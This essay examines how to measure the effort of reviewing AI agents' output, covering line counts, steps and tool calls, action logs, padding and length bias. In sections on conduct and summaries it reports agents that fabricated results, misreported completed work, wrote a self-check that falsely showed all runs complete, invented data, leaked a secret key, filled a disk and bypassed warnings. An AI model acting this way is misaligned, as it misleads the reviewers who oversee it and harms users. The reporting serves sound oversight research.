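Software engineers were relating lines to effort long before AI agents existed. The best-known attempt is the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which Barry Boehm published in 1981. Its basic form is

effort = a × (thousands of lines)^b

where effort is in person-months. For small teams on familiar ground, a is 2.4 and b is 1.05. For software that has to work within tight hardware or operating constraints, a is 3.6 and b is 1.20. Projects in between use 3.0 and 1.12. A familiar program of 10,000 lines should therefore take about 27 person-months, and one of 100,000 lines about 302, or 11 times as much. Under tight constraints the same increase in size raises effort almost 16-fold, from 57 person-months to 904.

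Because COCOMO's exponent b is above 1, effort grows faster than lines of code. Equivalently, lines grow as effort to the power of 0.83 to 0.95, a range that includes the 0.9 estimated from SWE-bench Verified. The agreement may be a coincidence, since COCOMO describes whole programs of thousands of lines and the SWE-bench fixes average 14 lines. COCOMO also predicts the effort of producing software, so its exponents are not evidence about review time.

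COCOMO's numbers come from fitting recorded effort and line counts for only 63 programs, according to Shape of Code's *Another nail for the coffin of past effort estimation research* (2021). Line counts were once a more sensible measure, according to the post, because there were few ready-made libraries until about the early 1990s. Different teams wrote similar programs more or less from scratch and knew roughly how long they would be. Today a programmer can call a library in one line instead of writing thousands.

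Some later research tested lines of code on a problem closer to review. Models that predict which files contain bugs help a team decide what to inspect first. Researchers usually weigh the expected bugs against the effort of dealing with them, and assume that this effort is proportional to lines of code. *Is lines of code a good measure of effort in effort-aware models?* (Shihab, Kamei and colleagues, 2013) checked that assumption on four open-source projects that had recorded actual effort. A combination of size, complexity and churn (how much the code had changed) measured effort better than lines alone. Compared with the study's best predictor, lines underestimated effort by about 66%, so a job that the better measure puts at 30 hours would look like about 10.

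Shihab and colleagues did find that ranking files by lines flagged much the same files as ranking them by the better measure, so a team that only wants to know which change will take longer to check can probably use changed lines. A claim about growth also requires knowing how much longer, and an error that varies with the size of the job would change the exponent.

Lavazza, Rotoloni and Morasca (2025), in *Critical Considerations on Effort-aware Software Defect Prediction Metrics*, showed mathematically that a model's score depends on which property of the code is assumed to drive effort. They then evaluated the same model once with lines and once with cyclomatic complexity. The results could differ considerably, and they concluded that the usual scores are "size-aware, rather than effort-aware". Studies of AI output face the same problem. A study that estimates review time by multiplying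 changed lines by a fixed number of seconds has assumed that time grows linearly with lines, so it can't report linear growth as a finding.

### Rules for counting

Suppose an agent's diff has 2,400 changed lines. Of these, 1,400 are in a generated file that records the exact version of every library. Another 600 come from moving a 300-line file to another folder, because the diff lists each line once as deleted and once as added. The remaining lines are 250 lines of tests and 150 lines of program code. The size of the change is 2,400 lines if everything counts, 1,000 without the generated file, 400 if the moved file is also excluded, and 150 if only program code counts. The following rules make such counts comparable.

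1. Exclude generated and moved files from the line count, and list them beside it. The reviewer still has to confirm that a tool really generated the file and that the moved code is unchanged, but does not read them line by line. If the agent edited the moved file, count the edited lines. Cost estimators have long made a similar distinction. *Software Made Simple* (2018) describes a method that gives new, modified and reused lines different weights, because reusing existing code takes less effort than writing it.

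2. Count added plus deleted lines, leave out context lines, and give the number of files. Net lines, which are additions minus deletions, can hide a great deal of work. A change that replaces 100 lines with 100 different ones has a net size of zero.

3. Report tests and program code separately. Reviewers may read tests faster or skip them, and AI systems differ widely in how many they add. In the example, a total of 400 lines would hide the fact that most of them are tests.

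4. With any token count, name the model, its tokenizer, the reasoning setting and the harness, and state whether reasoning is included. To compare text from different models, count words, or run all of it through the same tokenizer.

5. Measure several runs of each task and give the median and the range. If only one run exists, as is usual in everyday work, say so.

6. Report the deliverable and the action log as two separate sizes, and record which of them the reviewer read. For the example, a usable entry would be "150 lines of code and 250 of tests in six files; log of 90,000 tokens, which the reviewer did not open".

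## Counting steps and reading action logs

Most harnesses report the number of steps in the action log, but steps can vary widely in how much they leave a reviewer to check. If a step is one turn of observing, deciding and acting, its size depends on how much the harness lets the agent do before it observes again. In one step, an agent may click a button or run a script that rewrites two hundred files.

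### One action per turn or several

*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 108 jobs that people do on a desktop computer, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The agent makes one tool call per step in the single-action setting and can make several in the batched setting. The figures below are averages per job, with a limit of 500 steps.

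| Agent and setting | Steps | Tool calls | Output tokens | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, batched | 95 | 150 | 37,100 | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 103 | 482 | 224,000 | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single action | 191 | 191 | 259,500 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 161 | 597 | 150,000 | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single action | 318 | 318 | 150,500 | 13.9% |

In the batched setting, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took almost the same number of steps, but Opus made more than three times as many tool calls and wrote six times as many tokens. A reviewer who looked only at step counts would expect the two logs to take about equally long to read.

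Batching roughly halved the steps that Claude Opus 4.7 took on the same jobs, nearly doubled its tool calls and left its output tokens unchanged, so whether its runs became shorter or longer depends on the unit. Elsewhere the paper puts the batched run at about 190 steps, which would make the drop smaller. Part of the rise in calls may come from the 500-call limit, which applies only to single-action runs. The averages also include failed runs, which are the large majority, so they describe attempts more than finished work.

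Tool calls also vary in how much they do and how much there is to read. The Claude models acted through a ready-made tool for clicking, typing and similar actions, while the other models wrote short Python programs to control the mouse and keyboard. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its activity on code, files and direct connections to other programs, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and 37% on the screen. A single call that edits a spreadsheet's underlying file can replace dozens of clicks, but the reviewer then has to read code to see what changed. Other calls contain almost nothing to read, such as waiting for the screen to catch up, which made up 13.9% of all actions.

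Step counts are even more ambiguous for teams of agents. Suppose a lead agent takes 12 steps and hands parts of the job to five helpers, which work at the same time and take 40 steps each. The lead agent's log has 12 steps, the longest chain from start to finish has 52, and the whole team took 212. The 12-step count is the easiest to find because the harness opens the lead agent's log first, but a reviewer who wants to know everything the team did has 212 steps to consider.

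### Steps against human completion time

Yuan and colleagues also compared steps with human completion time. They grouped the jobs by whether a person needs under 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, or over two hours, and averaged the steps that five AI models used on each job. The models averaged 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the quickest jobs and on none of the longest. They averaged 301 to 450 steps on 18.9% of the quickest jobs and 42.9% of the longest.

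The number of steps therefore rises with human time, but the agents' results followed human time less closely. Of the jobs that people do in under 30 minutes, 44.4% were hard for the agents by the paper's scoring, and only 11.1% were easy. For example, a person easily closes a moving pop-up window, while an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be. The percentages for steps and for results imply different numbers of quick jobs, so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of the trend than for its rate.

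Comparing these jobs with the benchmark's first version gives a rough estimate of how steps grow with human time. In the first version, the median job took a person about two minutes and the average run took about 30 steps. Human time therefore rose 48-fold between the versions, while steps rose about 11-fold, using the 318 steps of single-action Opus 4.7. This means steps grew roughly as human time to the power of 0.6. If review time were proportional to steps, it would be clearly sublinear in human time.

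That estimate is fragile because the two versions contain different kinds of job, and the 500-step limit holds down the count on the longest jobs, which lowers the exponent. The choice of setting matters as much. Replacing the count of 318 with the batched count of 161 gives an exponent of about 0.4, although the jobs and the model are the same. A fit of review time against steps needs the same harness for short and long jobs, or the exponent will partly reflect the harness.

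### Whether agents take more steps than people

Published comparisons of agents and people count different things, so their results appear to contradict each other. In two studies of computer use, agents took more steps than people needed, and in a third they took 96.4% fewer actions.

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) worked out the shortest route a person could take through each of the 369 tasks in the first OSWorld. Two graduate students wrote down the clicks, keystrokes and other actions, checked each other's routes and confirmed that each one worked. Outside the tasks about the operating system itself, they avoided scripts unless the task's original source used one, because an ordinary user would not write them. They also counted the steps a second way, treating all the actions a person could take from the same screenshot as one step. This grouping cut the average route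 for spreadsheet tasks from 13.2 steps to 4.5.

The paper's main finding is that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. These figures are the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, divided by its efficiency scores, 15.6% on the first count and 9.6% on the grouped one. The efficiency score weights each success by the person's steps divided by the agent's steps and averages over all tasks. It then reduces the result according to how much of the step limit the agent used on tasks it failed. If an agent took the shortest route on every task it solved but used half the limit on its failures, its score would be half its success rate. The division would then give 2, even though no successful run was longer than necessary. The 2.7 and 4.3 therefore combine the length of successful runs with the steps used on failed ones.

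A failed run can be very long even when the task is small. Abhyankar and colleagues examined an agent that had to make Bing the default search engine in a browser. It failed after using all 100 steps it was allowed, 72 of them in loops where it kept clicking in the wrong part of the window.

*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct ratio, comparing agents with people who had never used the applications before. On simple tasks, people took 5.6 steps on average, and agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many. On complex tasks, people took 41.4 steps on average, and agents took 1.2 to 2.1 times as many. The agents could only move and click the mouse, scroll, type, go back or forward a page, and wait. They could not run scripts, so a step was much the same for agents and people.

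Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, found the opposite. They gave 16 work tasks, including data analysis, writing and design, to 48 hired professionals and four agent systems. On tasks that both groups completed, the agents took 96.4% fewer actions and 88.3% less time. The agents could write programs and did so for nearly everything, even slides and logos. For the professionals, the recording software logged every key press and click.

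Wang and colleagues point out that a human action in their data may be typing a short phrase, while an agent action may be typing an entire file. They reduced the mismatch by merging runs of key presses and scrolls, which cut the average human record from 5,831 actions to 981. Across all the tasks, the average agent run had 33.8 actions, 96.6% fewer than the merged human record and 99.4% fewer than the unmerged one. Merging of this kind cannot make the units equal, because a person who builds a chart by hand has no single action that corresponds to running a plotting script.

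The results are compatible because agents take more steps than people when both work through the screen, but far fewer when the agents write programs. METR likewise remarks that agents take fewer actions than people on its software tasks. Wang and colleagues also grouped actions into stages, such as cleaning the data or making the slides. Although the number of actions differed about thirtyfold, the human and agent workflows had 83.0% of their stages in common, almost always in the same order.

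A step count cannot stand in for human effort when estimating review time. If one of an agent's 34 steps wrote a 900-line program, the reviewer may have more to read than after an hour of recorded clicking, even though "34 steps" suggests a small job to someone who pictures 34 clicks.

### Long runs, good work and a million tiny steps

Some people treat a long run as a sign of thorough work, so they might read less of it. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer runs had better results. Nine AI agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists proposed. An AI judge scored the 135 submissions by the share of the scientists' requirements they met.

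They compared each agent's runs with one another across the 15 problems using Somers' D, which is 1 when longer runs always score higher, −1 when they always score lower, and 0 when there is no tendency either way. For steps, it was 0.016 on requirements about honesty and 0.008 on requirements about the science. For running time, it was −0.023 and −0.056, respectively. All four values are close to zero, though with 15 problems per agent the uncertainty is about 0.2 in either direction. A benefit from longer work could also be hidden if agents took longer and scored worse on the harder problems.

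Comparing different agents on the same problem gave a clearer result. Agents that ran longer met fewer requirements, with a Somers' D of about −0.32 for the science. Lee and colleagues attribute this largely to differences between the agents, because the slowest ones were also among the weakest. Step counts are hardly usable in such a comparison, because each agent ran in its own harness and the harnesses record steps at different levels of detail. Kimi-K3 recorded a median of 4,409 steps and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 261, although DeepSeek ran for a median of 19.5 hours.

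An extreme case of many small steps is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle with language models and made no mistakes. They gave each agent a single move to work out, had several agents work on each move independently, and accepted an answer once it led every other answer by a set number of votes.

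A step here is one move, a definition the researchers assumed from the start. Counting model calls would give a larger figure. If an answer had to lead by three votes, for example, each move would need at least three calls, so a run of about one million steps would take over three million calls.

A reviewer has little to do at the end of this Tower of Hanoi run. A short program can replay the moves, confirm that each one obeys the rules, and check that the stack ends on the right peg. The same program works for ten disks or twenty, though it takes longer to run. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of steps while the reviewer's time stays about the same, so the exponent relating review time to step count is close to zero.

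Human completion time is no clearer for this job. A person moving one disk a second would need twelve days without a break, but as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, someone could write code that solves the puzzle, which takes a programmer minutes. The job is useful for testing whether models can carry out very long procedures without error, but as evidence about review it represents only jobs in which every step follows the same rule and a program can test that rule. Repairing a billing program over a thousand steps is different, because each step may depend on a judgement that no simple rule covers.

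### When the deliverable is enough

A reviewer may be judging an agent's result or its conduct. To judge the result, the reviewer often needs only the deliverable. If a repaired program passes thorough tests and its diff is sound, the agent's forty abandoned attempts don't affect whether the reviewer should accept the repair. Review time then depends on the size and difficulty of the deliverable, not on the step count.

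Some deliverables are reports of what the agent did. A reader who has only a research paper, for example, must trust that the agent ran the experiments and got the reported numbers. Lee and colleagues collected 135 submissions, and the judge compared each paper with its code and the records of its runs. It found that 114 failed at least one honesty requirement. In 85 papers the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 included claims of work that the agent had not completed.

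One agent, Claude Fable 5, planned to run its experiments at two settings but scheduled one group of them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but based it on the faulty schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing. A reviewer who read only the paper and the result of the check would have found nothing wrong, because finding the gap required the plan from earlier in the agent's work.

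An agent's conduct matters whenever it can affect anything besides the deliverable. Yuan and colleagues added checks for harmful side effects to some of their 108 jobs. In one, an agent uploaded a software project to a code-hosting site and included a file containing a secret key. In another, an agent mixing audio saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes free, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk.

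In both cases, checking that the task was done was not enough, but a reviewer could have found the problem without the log. The key was among the files the agent had sent, so a reviewer who opened every file would have seen it. The full disk left no trace in the audio mix, but anyone who inspected the computer afterwards could have found it. The automatic checks mostly examine what the agent left behind, including damaged documents, new administrator rights and programs still running. The log also shows that the agent had seen the warning sign before it went ahead, which helps a reviewer decide whether to give the agent another job.

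In Yuan and colleagues' study of 216 runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, an agent extracted an application's hidden data in about 14% of the tasks and bypassed the screens that a user would normally work through in about 33%. One agent repeatedly forced an office program to close and dismissed its warnings about recovering documents. The finished file can look correct after any of this, so a reviewer who cares about the agent's methods has to read the log.

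Even a complete log contains only what the agent did and saw, so it can leave out facts the reviewer needs. In one of the jobs, a manager raises the hardware budget and changes the approved supplier in a chat channel while the agent is filling in a purchase order. An agent that never checks the channel again follows the old rules, and its log doesn't show that they changed, so the reviewer needs to see the channel as well.

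### What reading a log costs

A reviewer who does need the log has far more to read than the deliverable. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports how long the slowest kind of reading takes. Labelling 30 recordings of people and agents using computers, action by action, took about 25 minutes per recording. The recordings averaged 78 actions, so each action took about 19 seconds.

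At that pace, going through the 482 tool calls of an average batched Opus 4.8 run on OSWorld 2.0 would take more than two and a half hours, longer than the 1.6 hours a person would need to do the median task. Labelling takes more work than reading for signs of trouble because it requires several decisions about every action, so the figure is closer to an upper bound on review time than to an estimate of it. Still, it suggests why reviewers would rarely read whole logs, and why a log needs some structure before anyone can review it in a reasonable time.

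Grouping steps into episodes gives an action log structure. An episode is a run of consecutive steps that serve one purpose, such as finding the cause of a fault. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues describe the same activity at four levels: the physical action (a click), its effect on the interface (a dialog box closes), the method (editing a document) and the goal (sending the finished report). Their rule starts a new group when the application, the method or the object being worked on changes. The rule matters because people and software disagree about where to divide a log. Of 136 errors the researchers inspected in their software's method labels, 93.4% came from dividing the record in different places and only 6.6% from labelling the same stretch differently. Episode counts are therefore comparable only between logs divided by the same rule.

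Reviewers also need to check episode labels against the actions. Wang and colleagues grouped actions automatically, by finding large changes on the screen and having a language model merge neighbouring pieces that belonged together. When an agent failed to read some receipts, it invented the figures, but the label for that stretch still described extracting data from the receipts, much as the instruction had. Reviewers who read only the labels would not have known that the figures were invented.

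### Recording a run

The billing repair from the start shows how to turn a log into something a reviewer can use. The run and its figures are invented. First the team writes down its definition of a step, which is one turn by the agent or a helper, including turns in which the agent only waits. It also records the harness, the batching setting and the step limit. Then it counts tool calls separately from steps and notes any call that ran a script, because one script may make hundreds of changes. Next it groups the steps into episodes and marks every step that changed something outside the workspace, the folder or machine set aside for the agent.

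| Episode | Steps | Tool calls | Steps that changed something outside the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | 14 | 30 | 0 |
| Find the cause | 21 | 44 | 0 |
| Write the repair | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Test and correct it | 22 | 33 | 1: added test invoices to a shared database |
| Send the change and tell the team | 5 | 6 | 2: sent the code, posted a message |
| Total | 70 | 125 | 3 |

Someone judging the repair reads the diff and runs the tests, and may not need the table. To judge conduct, a reviewer reads the three marked steps in full and skims the rest. The test invoices matter most because they do not appear in the diff and could end up in a customer's account. The marked steps should also include any that are hard to undo, such as deleting shared files, changing who has access to a system or spending money.

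In conduct review, the time spent on careful reading depends mostly on the number of outside changes. If a job twice as long has 140 steps but still only three or four outside changes, the careful reading barely increases. Marking those changes does take longer, because someone has to check every tool call to be sure none was missed. Software can flag many of them, for instance by listing every connection to another machine, but a search of the logged commands can miss a change made inside a script. A harness that blocks outside changes until a person approves them avoids most of this work, and the number of approval requests is then a better guide to review time than the number of steps.

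## Separating padding from items to check

A reviewer spends time getting through the material and judging the parts of it that could be wrong. The simplest model adds the two:

review time = size ÷ reading speed + number of items × minutes per item

Padding lengthens only the reading time. The two invented coding jobs follow this model, with a reading speed of 12 lines per minute and 5 minutes for each item to check. In the third row below, a wordier agent does the large job and writes twice as many lines for the same 15 decisions.

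| Job | Lines | Items to check | Reading | Checking | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 4 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Large | 600 | 15 | 50 minutes | 75 minutes | 125 minutes |
| Large, padded | 1,200 | 15 | 100 minutes | 75 minutes | 175 minutes |

The padding doubles the size of the job and raises review time by 40%, although it adds nothing that could be wrong. The percentage increase depends on how long each item takes to check. At one minute per item, padding raises review time for the large job from 65 minutes to 115, an increase of 77%. At 20 minutes per item, review time goes from 350 minutes to 400, an increase of only 14%. Padding therefore has the largest proportional effect in routine work, where each item is quick to confirm.

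Real reviewers vary their reading speed. If a reviewer recognised the extra 600 lines as padding and skimmed them at 60 lines a minute, they would add only 10 minutes to the review, but the reviewer might miss a real change among them. The model also treats items as equal and independent, so any conflict between two parts of the work has to count as a separate item.

In a randomised trial at Meta, reviewers spent time on material they could have ignored. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, tested a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a suggested code change for the author. Reviews took over 5% longer when reviewers could see the suggestions, because they stopped to check them. The increase disappeared when Meta collapsed the suggestions for reviewers and showed them only to authors.

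### The forms padding takes

To train a model that shortens code changes, Luo and colleagues created bloated examples by having a language model inflate concise human fixes according to a list of bad habits. The list includes comments that explain unchanged code, reordered imports, extra blank lines, needless wrapper functions, rewrites of a whole function to change a small part, and new code that duplicates features the program already has.

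Only some of these are strictly padding, such as comments on unchanged code, which add reading but can't break the program. The reviewer has to check a hand-written copy of an existing feature as well as read it, because it could introduce bugs.

Padding in prose may be a restatement of the request, a stock caveat, or a finding repeated in the summary, body and conclusion. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured padding on 304 simple prompts. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that was correct, clear and sufficient, then counted how many more characters each of 76 models produced. The typical excess varied about tenfold across models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest, about 23 characters, and newer models tended to be slightly wordier.

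Whether a sentence is padding or an item to check depends on what the work is for. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in one word, while three newer models added its diameter or mass. Those facts could be wrong, but they don't matter to someone who only wanted the name, so they are padding. In a draft textbook, they would be items to check.

In an action log, padding consists of dead ends, unnecessary steps and the repeated file views that fill the most expensive runs. A dead end can still be useful. If the log shows that a simpler repair failed, the reviewer doesn't have to ask why the agent didn't use it.

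### How much of the extra length is padding

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied what the extra lines in AI-written code changes contain. They took 7,660 successful runs of 18 models, split each code change into blocks of adjacent changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

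On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Goel and colleagues defined "extra edits" as all edits to tests plus the unneeded blocks elsewhere. Tests made up 61% of these, program code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%.

On average, 11% of the code blocks in an AI-written change were unneeded, a slightly smaller share than in the human changes. But the benchmark's tests miss some behaviour that a fix needs. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if it had the same effect on behaviour as the human fix, the agents went from 2.3 percentage points better than people to 4.5 points worse, so the comparison with people is too close to settle.

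Goel and colleagues probed unneeded blocks of code with extra inputs and found that 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on inputs close to those in the task. A reviewer has to judge such blocks, so most of the unneeded code was not padding. If the padded job's extra 600 lines contained six such blocks, its review would take 205 minutes instead of 175.

The mix of extra edits also changes with the kind of work. In DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer jobs that mainly involve building new features, code made up 58% of the extra edits and tests only 26%. About a fifth of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, much the same as for people. On short fixes, a reviewer can set most of the extra length aside as tests and documentation, but on long jobs more of it needs checking.

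*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that extend their own code over several rounds. It measured verbosity as the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. The agents' share was 2.3 times that of 473 open-source projects, and it rose over the rounds in 75.5% of runs. Asking for clean code lowered the starting share by up to about a third but did not slow the growth. If the share also rises in long projects generally, lines will grow faster than items to check. The comparison with human projects is weaker evidence, because the patterns came partly from wasteful code that agents had written, and those projects solved different problems.

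Studies disagree about whether AI-generated code contains more duplication than human-written code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 27.57% of the lines in human-written files were duplicates, substantially more than in AI-generated files, mainly because people copied code between files. The AI-generated files had more comments. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) compared pull requests (code changes submitted for review) and found significantly more redundant code in those from agents. Both results may be right, because the first study compared whole files and the second compared single changes.

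According to *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026), excessive complexity and redundant comments are the most common problems in hard-to-read AI code, while hard-to-read human code more often lacks explanation. Missing explanation makes a change shorter but slower to check.

*When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compared written answers from AI with accepted human answers to the same questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design chips. It found that 65.7% of the AI answers were redundant, against 4.4% of the human ones. The redundancy came largely from offering several solutions. For a reader who wants one fix, this is worse than padding, because they have to judge each solution before choosing.

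### Whether raters reward length

AI developers often use people's preferences between answers to train and compare models, so a preference for long answers could encourage padding. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from a French government-backed site where users choose between two anonymous answers. After controlling for the model, formatting and language, they found that an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which is a 52% chance instead of 50% between otherwise equal answers. They stress that a longer answer may win because it is more complete.

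Other studies found a larger effect of length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed human votes on research questions and found that a difference in length shifted the win rate by 21.4%, more than any citation measure did. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, put the bias towards longer responses at 12.9% for human judges and 17.3% for AI judges. None of these figures separates the effect of length from that of completeness.

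Pairs of answers that people rate as equally good help to separate padding from items to check. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, judges that picked a winner from such a pair chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The share ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on 50 pairs in which one answer expanded the other without adding facts, and on other pairs in which the longer answer was more complete. All five could recognise completeness. Claude also marked the filler down, so not all AI judges prefer padding.

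Clear marking instructions seem to remove the preference for longer answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six AI configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and grade one another's answers against a rubric, a list of what earns marks. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. But the configurations that wrote more did no better overall, and Lin found no evidence that the graders rewarded length itself.

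Training a model on rubrics can still make its answers longer. In an experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and the model met more of the rubric points that require something to be present. The longer answers also contained more claims, each of which could be wrong, so a reviewer would have more to check as well as more to read.

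Researchers have less evidence that any of this explains wordy code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI code quality, describes training that rewards length as a plausible cause, but the studies supporting this idea did not examine code.

Some benchmarks now charge for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula for HealthBench Professional, a set of medical questions:

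adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000)

On a scale from 0 to 1, an answer of 4,400 characters loses about 0.07 for its length. On a related benchmark with a steeper length penalty, the adjustment changed the ranking of the report's models. The penalty is the same for a useful paragraph as for an equally long empty one, so it corrects for average verbosity but is a poor measure of padding in any single answer.

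### Longer work that is quicker to check

Tests are the largest part of the extra length on short fixes, and they can catch bugs. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the changed code of 271 tasks. The tests that agents had added caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. But the agents' tests caught only 31.2% of the bugs in unneeded code, so they help a reviewer least with changes nobody asked for.

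In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 65.0% of respondents said they run or inspect tests when checking non-trivial logic in AI-written pull requests, compared with 52.1% for human-written ones. But only 15.0% said they trust AI output if its tests pass.

In this model, added tests save time only when there are enough items to check. If the large job came with 300 more lines of tests, reading would take 25 minutes longer. If the tests cut the checking time per item from 5 minutes to 3, checking the job's 15 items would take 30 minutes less, and the review would last 120 minutes instead of 125. With only 4 items, the same tests would save 8 minutes of checking but add 25 minutes of reading.

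The form of an explanation can affect how well people check it, and a word count doesn't measure that. In a user study in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people located the exact faulty step in an AI's reasoning 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% of the time with ordinary step-by-step text. They took no longer with the graph.

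Spreading the same content over more words may even help the reader. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) studied when people ask a chatbot to clarify its answers. In conversations about finance, longer answers made these requests more likely if the answers were dense with information, but not if they were sparse. Length alone was not consistently associated with difficulty.

A short change can involve a large decision. Changing one line so that a billing program rounds down instead of to the nearest cent alters many invoices. A reviewer can read the line in five seconds but may need an hour to find out whether the contracts allow the change. *Exploring Semantic Stability Across Reviews in the Linux Kernel* (2026) concludes that no automated measure can replace an expert in deciding whether a small edit is cosmetic or has an outsized effect.

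Edits that look like tidying often hide changes in what the code does. A refactoring is a reorganisation of code that is meant to leave its behaviour alone. *SemaDiff* (2026) collected 183 sets of changes that each included a refactoring, and its annotators judged that 88 of them altered behaviour. Some of the alterations were very hard to spot.

A summary saves reading time only if the reader trusts it. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions of 23,247 agent-written pull requests with the code. An automatic score flagged 406 descriptions (1.7%) as badly mismatched. When checked against human labels, the score found only about 55% of the mismatches, so the real share may well be higher.

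Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 mismatches by hand, including partial ones. In 45.4% the description listed changes the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. A reviewer can catch a false claim by looking for the change it describes, but finding an omission requires reading the diff, which the summary was meant to avoid.

### Ways to count the items

For reports and other prose, researchers split the text into atomic claims. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as an indivisible, verifiable fact about a single thing or a relationship between things that makes sense on its own. The sentence "The company, founded in 1998, opened its third factory last year in Spain" contains four claims by a strict count: the founding date, the opening last year, the location and the number of factories. A reviewer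 assessing the firm's exposure to Spanish wages may need to check only the location.

A second method is to count the points in a rubric. Before the job starts, the team lists what the work must get right, and each point is an item. Padding can't change this count, because the rubric doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. But the rubric leaves out anything the agent did unasked, such as behaviour changes in unneeded code, so a reviewer has to add those afterwards.

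For code, the items to check are changes in behaviour. Software can make a first count using the procedure of Goel and colleagues, which treats adjacent changed lines as one block and merges blocks separated by at most one unchanged line. Someone then removes each block in turn and runs the program on a few inputs to see whether its behaviour changes. A block with no effect on behaviour is padding, unless it is a test or an explanation that helps the reviewer. This method misses changes that take effect only in combination, and a single block may contain two decisions.

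### How far two people would agree

Annotators agree well on how to split a text into claims but poorly on which parts deserve checking. In *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026), annotators who broke personal health stories into atomic claims agreed 92% of the time. In *VISTA* (2025), annotators' lists of the claims in a conversation overlapped by 75% (shared claims divided by all distinct claims on either list). They were editing an automatically generated list, which probably raised the figure. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), three annotators judged the quality of such splits, and all three agreed in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the criterion.

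Annotators agree less when they have to find or select claims themselves. For *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two annotators counted the relevant claims missing from a list, and their counts correlated at 0.58. For *ClaimPT* (2026), annotators marked the passages of Portuguese news articles that contained claims, and their choices overlapped by 34%. Earlier work on finding claims typically reports agreement of 30 to 50%.

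Studies of code show the same difference between sorting and interpreting. In *HaPy-Bug* (2025), reviewers labelled the individual lines of bug fixes and reached a kappa of 0.82 to 0.84, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026), evaluators labelled each part of a change as the fix itself, a consequence of the fix or unrelated, and their labels overlapped by 56%. They agreed much better on which parts were unrelated than on which were fix and which were consequence, so people may find it easier to agree on what to set aside than on what the remaining parts do.

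Suppose two people each list 20 items. At 75% overlap they share about 17 of them, at 56% about 14, and at 34% about 10. The count is 20 in every case, and the model uses only the count, so it can still work when people disagree a good deal about which items to list.

The evidence shows that people disagree about what counts as "an item that matters", so the count may be as subjective as an estimate of difficulty. Whether this disagreement damages a claim about growth depends on its form. Someone who splits everything twice as finely will find 8 and 30 items in the two invented jobs instead of 4 and 15. This changes only the unit, so the growth exponent of review time against items is about 1.2 for both counters.

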